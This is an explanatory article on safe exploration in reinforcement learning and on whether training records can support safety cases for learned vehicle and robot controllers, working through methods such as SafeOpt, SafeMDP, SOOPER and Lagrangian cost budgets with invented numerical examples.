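# Safe exploration as evidence in safety cases for learned driving and robot controllers

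## What are safe exploration and safety cases, and how could one serve the other?

Safe exploration is the study of how a learning agent can try new behaviour while breaking few or no safety constraints. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Safety cases come from safety engineering, where companies write them to persuade a regulator, a customer or their own management that a plant or vehicle is fit to operate.

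Developers who want to put a learned controller into a car or a robot have to convince other people that the finished controller is safe. They usually have a log of everything that went wrong while it was learning, and a clean log looks like useful evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on exactly what they want to prove.

### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward, which measures how well that step served the task. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) works through a simple case in which a wheeled vehicle has to deliver goods to a spot in a room. The vehicle's state comes from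 rings of range sensors that detect the goal, an obstacle and several unsafe zones. Its actions are speeds for the left and right wheels. A designer might reward it for every centimetre of progress towards the goal.

A policy is the rule that maps what the vehicle senses to what it does. An episode is one run, from the start until the vehicle arrives, crashes or runs out of time. Over many episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Eventually the developers stop adjusting the parameters, then test and release the resulting frozen policy.

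None of this works unless the agent sometimes takes actions whose results it cannot predict, which is called exploration. In a common method, epsilon-greedy, the agent acts at random a small fraction of the time and otherwise takes the action that looks best so far. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that such methods include nothing to keep the agent away from danger. This hardly matters in an Atari game, where the worst outcome is a lower score, but a robot helicopter exploring this way may fly into the ground. They also warn that more sophisticated exploration is not necessarily safer, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan over many steps could do more damage than one that acts at random.

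Algorithms with strong guarantees about exploration tend to assume ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other by some suitable policy, and so can eventually recover from any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observed that most physical systems are not ergodic, because they would break before they had explored much. A simulator can supply this property artificially by returning the vehicle, undamaged, to its starting point after a crash. A reset can't undo damage to a real robot or an injury to a pedestrian.

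Human learners explore safely without being told to. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice pilot of a model helicopter who spends a while lifting it barely off the ground and setting it down, always staying low enough to land safely if the power is cut.

Many developers do all or nearly all of the learning in simulation. Imrie and colleagues call this typical practice for physical systems, because learning takes an enormous number of attempts and simulated ones are cheap. But a policy may behave differently on the physical machine, a difference known as the sim-to-real gap. Closing that gap can require further learning on the machine itself, where errors can cause real harm.

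### How the problem got its name

The term "safe exploration" goes back at least to *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), in which Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues set out to define the problem for industrial plants. They tested their approach on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming can damage the turbine. They labelled any step fatal if its reward fell below a set threshold. The agent had to collect enough data to learn a good policy without taking a fatal step. It did so in both experiments, and they hoped to move on to a real plant.

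*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) divided the field into methods that change what the agent maximises, so that it counts risk as well as reward, and methods that change how it explores, for instance with advice from a teacher. A year later, Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration among five practical research problems in AI safety and judged it arguably the most studied of the five. In their example, an office cleaning robot should experiment with ways to mop without touching a wet mop to an electrical socket.

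They also described how engineers hard-coded an escape in practice. A helicopter's software might override the learned policy and climb whenever the helicopter got too close to the ground. This works well if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. They thought it unlikely that anyone could list everything that could go wrong for an agent that runs a power grid.

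In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei predicted that training would move from simulators into the real world because things like human behaviour are hard to simulate. They proposed that researchers adopt constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism, and they released Safety Gym, a set of test environments for measuring progress. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) announcement described the aim as algorithms that are safe even while they learn, and gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

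### Reward, cost and a budget

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent receives both a reward and a cost signal at each step. The cost signal indicates how unsafe the step was. The designer defines this signal, for example as 1 for every time step in an unsafe zone and 0 otherwise, and sets a cost budget, which limits how much cost may accumulate.

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. In the version that Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use, the task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

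$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d .$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action the policy picks in that state. The reward for that step is $r(s_t,a_t)$ and the cost is $c(s_t,a_t)$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight; with $\gamma=0.99$, a cost a hundred steps from now counts for a little over a third of the same cost now. $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, or average over many runs, since the starting state, the environment and the policy may all involve chance. The left half maximizes average reward, and the right half rules out any policy whose average discounted cost exceeds the budget $d$.

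With a separate limit on unsafe steps, a policy can't make up for collisions beyond the limit by making more progress. If the designer instead subtracted a penalty from the reward for each unsafe step, somebody would have to decide how many centimetres of progress a collision is worth, and a policy could offset its collisions by making enough progress.

A policy can satisfy a constraint on expected cost and still far exceed the limit on some missions. Imrie and colleagues require that their vehicle spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. Suppose a designer turns this into a budget of 20 and, for simplicity, leaves out the discount. A policy that spends no time there on nine missions and 150 steps on the tenth averages 15, which is within budget, yet it breaks the requirement badly on one mission in ten. Other constraints limit each run or each state, but average cost is the usual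 form. Because of these differences, "constraint violation" can mean different things in different papers. In general it is an event that the designer has declared unacceptable, such as a collision, a fall, or an accumulated cost above the limit.

So far the formula describes only the policy the agent should end up with, but exploration also involves the policies it uses along the way. If $\pi_n$ is the policy the agent uses in episode $n$, Wendl and colleagues require the cost constraint to hold for every $\pi_n$, from the first episode to the last. They set no such condition on reward, since a delivery robot can be clumsy while it learns as long as it isn't dangerous.

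### What a safety case contains

Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, trace safety cases to British rules of the 1980s that required operators of hazardous chemical sites to submit written reports on the dangers and how they controlled them. Both worked at a safety consultancy that advises makers of autonomous vehicles, and they describe safety cases as best practice in that industry since 2020, when the standard UL 4600 appeared. In their account, a safety case has three components: claims about the system's safety, which engineers break down until each is small enough to check; evidence, such as test results and hazard analyses; and a rationale, which is the argument for why the evidence supports the claims.

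All three hold only for particular conditions of use. For vehicles and robots, these conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, weather, speeds and tasks in which the system is meant to work. The top claim in Wagner and Carlan's template is therefore that the automated driver is safe enough to operate in its ODD. The template says "safe enough" because risk on the road never falls to zero. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standards for road vehicles define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk.

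Imrie and colleagues derive three requirements for the delivery vehicle. It should reach its goal before its energy runs out with a probability of at least 0.6, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and rarely hit the obstacle. They include the last requirement partly because someone has to go in and fetch a damaged vehicle, which puts that person at risk. The collision requirement is worded as no collision on any mission "with probability of 0.1", which presumably means that a collision may happen on at most one mission in ten. Under the literal wording, a vehicle that avoids the obstacle on only one mission in ten would pass, so the engineers would have to settle the wording before testing.

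With that settled, one branch of a safety case might look like this (the numbers are invented):

- Claim: on dry, level floors in one warehouse, at walking speed, the vehicle hits an obstacle on at most one mission in ten.
- Evidence: on 1,000 test missions in that warehouse, the frozen policy had 40 collisions.
- Argument: the test missions used the same layouts, loads and floor conditions as the deliveries will; the tested policy is the one that will ship; a separate sensor counted the collisions; and 40 in 1,000 is far enough below one in ten that luck is a poor explanation.

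The argument is usually the part of a safety case that fails. If the warehouse turns out to have a loading bay where rain blows in, the count of 40 collisions is still correct, but it no longer supports a claim about that part of the building. Loba and colleagues argue more generally that, for automated vehicles, collecting the documents that testing produces is no longer enough, because someone has to show how they support the claim that the level of risk is acceptable.

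### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose now that the vehicle learned on the warehouse floor itself, and that over several thousand training episodes it hit almost nothing. Its developers might want to make any of these claims:

- Training did little harm. Few constraint violations happened while the policy was still changing.
- The frozen policy is safe. Within its ODD, it will keep violations acceptably rare from now on.
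- There is good evidence that the frozen policy is safe. An outsider could examine the case and reasonably be convinced.

Readers can easily infer from harmless training that the resulting policy is safe, partly because of the terminology. García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning in which it matters to respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Under this definition, a method can be called safe for how it trains, for the policy it produces, or for both, and a reader has to check which.

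Either claim can be true without the other. The vehicle might have trained at night on an empty floor, with a technician ready to stop it. Its record would be spotless but would provide little evidence that it is safe during the day shift. Conversely, a policy may crash a hundred thousand times in a simulator, harming nobody, and drive well afterwards. Competitions have rewarded such policies. For example, the helicopter task in a 2009 reinforcement learning contest, which García and Fernández discuss, ranked entries by how they performed after the learning phase.

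A newly trained policy may be safe, but if nobody has tested it, there is no safety case to make for it. A well-supported safety case can also be wrong, because the arguments in safety cases are usually inductive, as Wagner and Carlan note, so true premises support the conclusion but don't guarantee it.

The 2008 turbine study shows the gap between the claims. Hans and colleagues reported that exploration never took a fatal step. For the policies they then computed from the data, they reported average reward, which was at or close to the best achievable. Because the reward included a penalty for humming, this is a reasonable sign of safety, but it is still an average, and they did not separately report how many fatal steps the finished policies took.

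The training record bears directly on the safety case when the vehicle keeps learning after delivery, on the customer's premises and among the customer's staff. Training is then part of normal operation, so the safety case has to cover harm during training. Wagner and Carlan want a safety case updated after every safety-relevant change to the system, and each adjustment of the policy seems to be one.

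When the policy is frozen, the exploration record is indirect evidence, because earlier versions of the policy produced most of it, perhaps with a person or a backup controller stepping in, and perhaps in conditions easier than the hardest the ODD allows. Thousands of episodes on the physical machine may still reveal things about its brakes, its sensors and the floor it runs on that no simulator contains. To use these findings in a safety case, a developer has to show which of them still hold for the version that ships.

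## How can an agent find the edge of a safe region it does not know?

A vehicle can learn how good its own brakes are only by using them, so braking makes a useful first example. Suppose that a car is driving straight at a wall. It is $x$ metres away and travelling at $v$ metres per second, and full braking slows it by $b$ metres per second every second. It needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop, so it can avoid the wall as long as

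$$v^2\le 2bx .$$

The combinations of distance and speed that satisfy this inequality make up the car's safe region, the set of states from which some controller can avoid all future violations. A car outside the region will hit the wall, even if it is still metres away.

If the developers knew $b$, they could calculate the region's edge. Suppose they know only that $b$ lies between 4 and 8 m/s². At 20 metres from the wall, the highest safe speed is then between 12.6 and 17.9 m/s. An agent that must not crash has to plan for the weakest brakes, so its limit is 12.6 m/s. The states up to that limit are its estimated safe region, the part of the safe region that its data and assumptions currently justify.

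The agent can enlarge its estimate of the safe region with gentle tests. It drives at 5 m/s and brakes fully when it is 20 metres away. Even the weakest brakes in the range would stop it in just over 3 metres, so the test is safe. After several tests, the measurements put $b$ between 6 and 7, and the highest speed the agent can show to be safe at 20 metres rises to 15.5 m/s. The agent has never driven that fast, so it calculates this speed with a formula, assuming that the brakes work as well from 15 m/s as from 5.

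If the car is on ice, where $b$ is 2, the true limit at 20 metres is 8.9 m/s, so the first estimate of 12.6 m/s was wrong before testing began. A car that relied on that estimate and braked at 20 metres would hit the wall at about 9 m/s, or 32 km/h. The agent reasoned correctly, but the range of $b$ it started from did not include ice.

### Growing the region from the inside

Most methods with formal safety guarantees follow the same steps as the car:

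1. Start from states or settings that the developers already know to be safe.
2. Fit a model to the data so far. For anything untested, the model has to supply a margin of error as well as a prediction.
3. Count something as safe only if it would be safe at the pessimistic end of that margin.
4. Run the next test inside the estimated safe region, usually near its edge, where a good result would let the region grow.
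5. Update the model and repeat, until no safe test would teach the agent anything useful.

SafeOpt, an influential method that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, tunes the settings of a system, such as the gains of a drone's controller. Each trial returns a noisy measurement of a quantity $f$ that must never fall below a threshold $h$. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the user has to supply a few settings known to be safe and a Lipschitz constant $L$, which caps how fast $f$ can change as the settings change.

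The model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that uses a handful of measurements to give a best guess and an uncertainty at every other point. The uncertainty grows with distance from the data. From these, SafeOpt computes an interval that should contain the true value of $f$, with lower end $l_t$ after $t$ rounds. A setting $a$ joins the safe set $S_t$ if some setting $a'$ that is already in the set can vouch for it:

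$$S_t=\{\,a : \text{some } a'\in S_{t-1}\ \text{has}\ \ l_t(a')-L\,d(a,a')\ge h\,\}.$$

Here $d(a,a')$ is the distance between the two settings. The rule takes the pessimistic value at a known point, subtracts the largest possible drop between that point and the new one, and checks that the result is still above the threshold.

In the braking example, the setting could be the car's speed when it starts to brake 20 metres from the wall, and $f$ the gap left when it stops. The threshold is zero. For speeds up to 16 m/s and brakes no weaker than 4 m/s², each extra metre per second can shrink the gap by at most 4 metres, so $L$ is 4. Suppose $b$ is really 6.5, and measurement noise keeps the lower end of each interval a metre below the true gap. A stop from 10 m/s leaves 12.3 metres, so the agent can be confident of at least 11.3. Dividing by 4 gives another 2.8 m/s, so the agent may try 12.8.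 The next trials take it to 14.4, 15.2 and 15.5. The speeds approach 15.7 m/s, a little short of the true limit of 16.1, because the agent can't measure the gap exactly.

The result depends heavily on $L$. If the developers had wrongly set it to 1, the car would have been allowed to try 21.3 m/s after its first stop, a speed from which it needs 35 metres to stop.

SafeOpt chooses each test from two groups of settings inside the safe set. Potential maximizers are settings that might turn out to be the best, and potential expanders are settings where a good result would add new ones to the set. SafeOpt tries the most uncertain candidate from the two groups. According to *Transductive Active Learning* (2024), this wastes effort because it enlarges the set in every direction, including those already known to be poor.

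Lipschitz constants are hard to determine, and several popular variants don't use them. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) modified SafeOpt to judge safety directly from the Gaussian process's interval. The most uncertain safe settings usually lay on the boundary of the safe set, so the algorithm explored there without a separate rule. The user no longer has to guess $L$, but the safety judgments now depend on the Gaussian process making correct assumptions about how smooth $f$ is.

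In the algorithm's standard form, the safe set can't shrink. As *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) explains, the algorithm intersects each new interval with all the earlier ones, so anything it has classified as safe stays classified that way even if the model later becomes less certain. This is sound if the system stays the same and the intervals are right. If a road freezes overnight, yesterday's interval for $b$ might be 6 to 7 and today's around 2, with no overlap. Anyone using the method outdoors would want to treat such a conflict as an alarm.

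SafeOpt may never reach some safe settings, however long it explores. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes the largest set it could reach, found by starting from the known safe settings and repeatedly adding everything the Lipschitz rule allows until nothing more qualifies. Settings on the far side of an unsafe gap stay out of reach, however good they are, unless the rule allows a step across the gap.

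### Getting back out

SafeOpt can try any setting next, because each trial starts fresh. A robot that moves through an environment has to travel to its next test, and it may not be able to leave. For example, a planetary rover could roll into a crater with a flat, harmless floor and get stuck because every way out is too steep.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended SafeOpt's rule to this case with an algorithm called SafeMDP. The agent may visit a new state only if SafeOpt's rule classifies it as safe and the agent can reach it in one step from the states it may already visit. The agent must also be able to return to those states by a route, of any length, that passes only through states classified as safe.

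The algorithm then looks for trusted states where a favourable measurement would let it classify new states as safe. It chooses the most uncertain of these, takes the shortest safe path there, measures, and updates the Gaussian process. It repeats this until no remaining candidate's uncertainty exceeds a set threshold. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never visits an unsafe state, never gets stuck, and eventually finds every state that any algorithm with the same measurement accuracy could have certified from the same start. They demonstrate the algorithm on digital terrain models, with a rover exploring an unknown map.

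Before SafeMDP, Moldovan and Abbeel guaranteed a return by restricting the agent to policies from which it could recover. They showed that working with the full set of such policies is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in general, so they used a smaller subset. Turchetta and colleagues point out that even this requires solving a large linear program at every step. SafeMDP needs less computation because it determines what is safe separately from where the agent can go.

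This method assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads and is unsure only about which places are safe. That is reasonable for a slow rover on firm ground, but much less so for a car on a wet bend, where turning the wheel may not turn the car. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) extends the ideas of reachable and returnable sets to non-linear systems. It concentrates the tests in a band around the boundary of the safe region and proves that reducing uncertainty there is enough, so the agent can leave much of the interior unexplored.

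### When the motion itself is unknown

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption that the agent knows how the system moves. The agent has a rough model from physics and has to learn the errors in that model while it operates. The paper defines safety as the ability to recover. For example, a self-driving car should always be able to get back to a reasonable speed in the middle of its lane.

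The region of attraction is the set of states from which a policy brings the system back to its goal. Control engineers find it using a Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. If the policy takes the system downhill at every step from every point below some height $c$, then a system that starts below $c$ stays below $c$ and ends up at the bottom. The engineer therefore only has to check a single step from each state instead of predicting a whole trajectory. For a mechanical system, total energy is often a good candidate for $V$.

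The agent doesn't know the result of that step exactly, so it uses the pessimistic end of its interval again. Let $u_n(s)$ be the highest value that $V$ could plausibly take one step after state $s$, given $n$ measurements. A computer can't check infinitely many states, so the method lays a grid over them and requires at each grid point below height $c$ that

$$u_n(s) < V(s)-K\tau ,$$

where $\tau$ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and $K$ combines the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the policy and $V$. The extra margin $K\tau$ covers the states between grid points. As measurements come in, $u_n$ falls, more grid points pass, and the agent can raise $c$. The policy changes as well: after each update, the algorithm looks for the policy that allows the largest $c$. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the region found in this way lies inside the true region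 of attraction with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the chance of error that the user accepts.

They tested a practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps balancing it. The rod never fell while a neural network policy was learning. The pendulum has only two state variables, its angle and angular speed, so a grid with 100 values for each has 10,000 points to check. A machine with twelve state variables would need $10^{24}$. Wendl and colleagues also object that the method relies on someone resetting the system by hand at every time step.

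### How far can the region grow?

In all of these methods, a better model lets the agent certify more states as safe, and a larger certified region gives it more data to improve the model. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, asked where this loop ends.

Safe equilibrium exploration (SEE) is an algorithm that represents the agent's knowledge as a list of possible next states for each state and action. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs that breaks no constraint and that the agent can always stay inside, whichever of the possible next states occurs. SEE computes the largest feasible zone that the current model allows, then explores that zone completely to rule out as many possible next states as it can. It repeats these two steps, and from one round to the next the zone never shrinks and the model never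 gets worse. The process stops at an equilibrium, where data from the zone can't improve the model any further and the model doesn't allow a larger zone.

Yang and colleagues prove that once the zone in this loop is as large as the current model allows, it can grow only if the agent rules out some outcomes for actions outside it. Earlier papers had mostly taken this for granted. Because all of the agent's data comes from inside the zone, ruling out those outcomes requires an assumption that connects the inside to the outside, such as a Lipschitz constant for the motion. Without such an assumption, the zone would not gain any new states, however many safe trials the agent ran.

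Yang and colleagues ran SEE on three small simulated problems with coarse grids, and it never violated a constraint. For a mass pushed along a line, it found the whole true feasible zone in 8 rounds. For a unicycle that had to avoid an obstacle, it found 96% of the zone in 10 rounds. For a pendulum, it stopped after 14 rounds with 52%. They can't tell whether the rest of the pendulum's zone was impossible to reach safely or whether SEE missed it, because ruling out every outcome that could be ruled out is computationally intractable and they used an approximation.

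The absence of violations is less impressive than it sounds, because the agent's assumptions held in the experiments. In the pushed-mass task, for instance, the initial model was a ball of possible outcomes drawn around the true one, so it always included the true outcome. The experiments show how far the agent gets under those conditions, but not what happens when its assumptions are wrong.

The outcome was sensitive to the Lipschitz constant. In the task with the pushed mass, the correct constant is 1.73, and SEE still found the whole zone at 1.90. At 2.00, which is 16% too high, it stopped after two rounds with about 1% of the zone. The starting knowledge mattered just as much. The default setup gave the agent an exact model of a small patch around the resting point, and without that patch it found only 0.04% of the zone.

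For a real system whose constant is unknown, they recommend starting with a value that is too high and lowering it until the zone is reasonably large, without going below the true value. But a zone that is too large also looks reasonable until something breaks. They also suggest estimating the constant from recorded data, by taking the steepest changes in many samples and extrapolating to the steepest possible change. This helps if the data includes the places where the system changes most abruptly, such as ice patches, which data from dry roads would miss.

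### Starting from a cautious policy

Grids and explicit lists of safe states don't scale to a walking robot or a car that steers by camera. SOOPER, an algorithm that Wendl and colleagues published in January 2026, doesn't map the safe region. It starts from a prior policy, a cautious controller that performs poorly but stays within the cost budget. This policy might come from a simulator or recorded data. The agent tries to improve on the prior policy and switches back to it whenever it risks exceeding the budget.

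At every time step $t$, the learning policy proposes an action $a_t$ in the current state $s_t$. SOOPER carries it out only if

$$\underbrace{\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\gamma^{\tau}c(s_\tau,a_\tau)}_{\text{cost so far}}\;+\;\underbrace{\gamma^{t}\,Q_n(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{pessimistic future cost}}\;<\;d ,$$

and otherwise the prior policy chooses the action. The budget $d$, the cost $c$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ are those of the constrained Markov decision process described earlier. $Q_n(s_t,a_t)$ is an estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action once and following the prior policy from then on. It is pessimistic because the algorithm adds a penalty at each predicted step that grows with the uncertainty of its learned model.

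Suppose, for illustration, that the cost budget is 10 and the run has used 4 so far. The proposed action would take the robot across a part of the floor where it has little experience. The model predicts a further cost of 3, and the penalty for uncertainty adds 4. The total is 11, so the prior policy takes over and drives the long way round. Twenty episodes later, the agent has more data from nearby and the penalty has dropped to 1. With the other figures unchanged, the total is 8 and the robot may cross. The range of permitted behaviour has grown, much as SafeOpt's safe set does, but without an explicit list of safe states.

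The rule works because it checks one action ahead. An action passes only if the budget has room for that action followed by the prior policy. So if the next proposed action fails the check, the agent can hand control to the prior policy and still stay within the budget on average.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, this scheme keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode. The theorem requires four assumptions:

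- Random disturbances are independent from step to step and follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution around zero.
- The dynamics, the reward and the cost are Lipschitz continuous, with constants that the developers know.
- The dynamics are not too irregular: they belong to a class of smooth functions, and the developers know an upper bound on their complexity.
- The prior policy meets the budget under every model of the dynamics that is plausible at the start, including the true one.

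The model's error margins must also be well calibrated, meaning that with high probability they contain the true dynamics everywhere and in every episode.

The theorem depends most on the fourth assumption. If the prior policy comes from a simulator, the developers need to know how wrong the simulator can be and have a policy that can handle any error within that margin. If an icy floor falls outside the margin, the theorem no longer applies, just as the braking estimate failed when $b=2$.

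The agent trains on runs simulated by its learned model, where it can try dangerous actions freely. Each run ends as soon as the switching rule would have switched to the prior policy, and the agent then receives only the modest reward that the prior policy would have earned. It therefore learns to find routes that don't trigger the switch. It also gets a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain. Earlier methods tended to enlarge the safe set first and learn the task afterwards. Wendl and colleagues describe ActSafe (2025), from an overlapping group, as one that guarantees safety and a near-optimal final policy but ignores reward while exploring, so it may perform badly until exploration ends. SOOPER does both at once, and Wendl and colleagues prove that its average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows.

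SOOPER was compared with three other algorithms on five simulated tasks, including one in which a small robot has to reach a goal without hitting vases or entering hazard zones. To imitate the sim-to-real gap, the prior policies were trained on altered physics, for example with different motor strengths, and all four algorithms then learned on the correct physics. SOOPER's safety cost stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks. Where another algorithm also stayed within the budget, SOOPER earned about as much reward or more. It also coped with random errors of up to 0.25 added to commands that range from −1 to 1, which break the first assumption.

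On these simulated tasks, the experimenters chose the size of the gap and trained priors that were cautious enough for it. Their hardware test is better evidence on this point because they did not choose the gap. A remote-controlled race car, receiving 60 commands a second, had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. In five runs with different random seeds, the car learned on the track until it earned roughly twice the reward of the prior policy, and it stayed within its safety budget throughout. When the experimenters repeated the test with a prior policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, the car again stayed within the budget.

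The version that drove the car models the dynamics with a group of neural networks and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions differ. Wendl and colleagues found these estimates reliable in practice, but nobody has proved them calibrated, so the experiments support the design of the algorithm more than they confirm the theorem.

The guarantee limits only expected cost, so a single run can still go far over the limit. In their simulations, Wendl and colleagues estimated cost by averaging 128 runs at a time. The guarantee also does not prohibit any particular state. On the race car task, the cost of hitting a tyre depends on the car's kinetic energy, so a light touch might stay within the limit. Wendl and colleagues leave guarantees for particular states to future work, along with learning in one continuous run without resets.

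A safety case can cite the theorem only for the learned policy combined with the switching rule and the prior policy. In the paper's tests, the switch activated less and less as training went on, which could tempt a developer to remove it and ship the learned policy alone. The theorem doesn't cover that policy, which learned by trying unsafe actions in imagined rollouts.

### Why something has to be given

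The table sets out what each method needs before the first trial.

| Method | What the agent has to find out | What it takes as given | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt (2015) | Which settings keep a measured quantity above a threshold | Some safe settings; a Lipschitz constant; a Gaussian process with correct error margins | Every trial, with high probability |
| SafeMDP (2016) | Which states are safe | Safe starting states with routes between them; exact knowledge of where each action leads; a Lipschitz constant; a smooth safety measure | Every visited state and a route back, with high probability |
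| Lyapunov method (2017) | How the system really moves | A policy that works near the goal; a Lyapunov function; Lipschitz constants; correct error margins; no random disturbances | Staying in the region of attraction, with high probability |
| SOOPER (2026) | How the system really moves | A prior policy that meets the budget under every plausible model; Lipschitz constants; a bound on complexity; Gaussian disturbances; correct error margins | Expected cost in every episode, with high probability |
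| SEE (2026) | How the system really moves | A list of possible outcomes that includes the true one; an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant; a starting zone that isn't empty; no random disturbances | Every visited state, with certainty |

A better algorithm cannot empty the third column. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) explains why, using a problem from earlier work called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two available actions. One brings unlimited benefit and the other unlimited harm, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. The agent can find out which is which only by trying one, and that trial may cause the harm. More intelligence would not help, because the agent has no information to reason from.

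They then study a milder problem in which the agent has some prior knowledge. In each round it sees a situation and either abstains, which always earns zero, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that committing earns a positive reward in familiar situations, and that the reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. If it abstains, it does not learn what committing would have earned.

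An agent that commits to an action in the first round without checking how unfamiliar the situation is can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. Many standard algorithms do this, because they begin by trying every action once.

Caution alone can't rule out large losses. Suppose there are $T$ rounds and every situation lies at a distance $T$ from anything familiar. In one world committing always earns 1, and in another it loses an amount proportional to $T$. The agent can't tell from what it knows which world it is in. If it ever commits, it risks the large loss, and if it never does, it may give up a total gain of $T$. Every algorithm therefore risks a loss proportional to $T$.

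Liaw and Plaut sort earlier work by how it avoids the problem. Some researchers assume that the agent knows the safety constraint in advance. Others give it a safe fallback action, usually along with a limit on how bad a single step can be and a known amount of slack in the constraint. A third group lets it ask a human mentor for help. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm instead relies on the option to abstain and on the limited rate of change. It commits only within a trusted distance of familiar cases, and only if the evidence doesn't already show that committing is harmful.

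How reasonable these assumptions are depends on the machine. A delivery robot in a warehouse can usually abstain by standing still, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway cannot safely do nothing, so its developers must build a fallback and show that it works.

Developers who cite one of these guarantees in a safety case therefore have to defend the assumption listed for it in the third column, and the exploration record is a poor source of evidence for that assumption. The agent used the assumption to decide where it could go, so it collected data only in places the assumption allowed. Developers need evidence from elsewhere, which for the braking car could mean friction measurements from every road surface in its operational design domain, together with a reliable way of keeping the car off the road when there is ice.

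## Do methods that set a cost budget keep to it while learning?

A safe region is a set of states. For example, a car with ordinary brakes that is 20 metres from a wall is inside the region at 10 m/s and outside it at 25 m/s. A cost budget instead separates policies whose average cost is within the budget from those whose average cost is above it.

A budget such as the warehouse vehicle's 20 unsafe time steps limits only the average across missions, so a single mission can't show whether a policy is within it. The developers have to run the policy many times and take the average, and if it is too high, the harm has already happened. Learning makes this harder because it changes the policy thousands of times, and any of those changes can put it over budget.

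### Why the best policy often uses the whole budget

A policy with an average cost of 12 and an average reward of 100 cannot be the best one within a budget of 20 if a reckless policy that ignores the budget costs 60 and earns 150 on average. Before each mission, the vehicle could choose between the two at random, using the reckless policy one time in six. Its average cost would then be exactly 20 and its average reward about 108.

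Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove a general result for problems with finitely many states and actions in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If every policy that earns the highest possible reward exceeds the budget, then every policy that earns the most reward within the budget has a cost exactly equal to it. The result carries over to a neural network only if the network can represent one of these best policies within the budget.

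A policy that has learned its task perfectly therefore leaves no margin in the safety case. Slightly harder conditions in the warehouse would put it over the limit. Developers who can't accept more than 20 unsafe steps on average should train with a budget below 20.

### Putting a price on cost

The Lagrangian method turns the budget into a price. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the average discounted reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_c(\pi)$ for its average discounted cost. The method looks for a policy that maximises

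$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr),$$

where $d$ is the budget and $\lambda\ge 0$ is the Lagrange multiplier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the multiplier a learned price of constraint violation. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their cost.
2. Raise $\lambda$ if the average is above the budget and lower it if the average is below, in proportion to the difference, but never below zero.
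3. Adjust the policy to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.

PPO-Lagrangian combines these steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in one update.

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ responds only to costs the agent has already incurred, as a small invented example shows. The vehicle's policy starts with an average cost of 12, and $\lambda$ starts at zero. Each update changes the average cost by $4(1-\lambda)$, so the cost rises while $\lambda$ is below 1 and falls while it is above 1. $\lambda$ rises by 0.02 for each unit of cost above the budget of 20 and falls at the same rate below it.

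After three updates the cost is 24, and it stays above the budget of 20 for eleven policies in a row, peaking at 34. At the peak, the penalty weight on cost has only just reached 1, and it keeps rising while the cost is above 20. By the time the cost returns to 20, the weight is 2, twice what would hold the cost steady. The cost then drops to about 6, the weight falls too far, and the cycle starts again.

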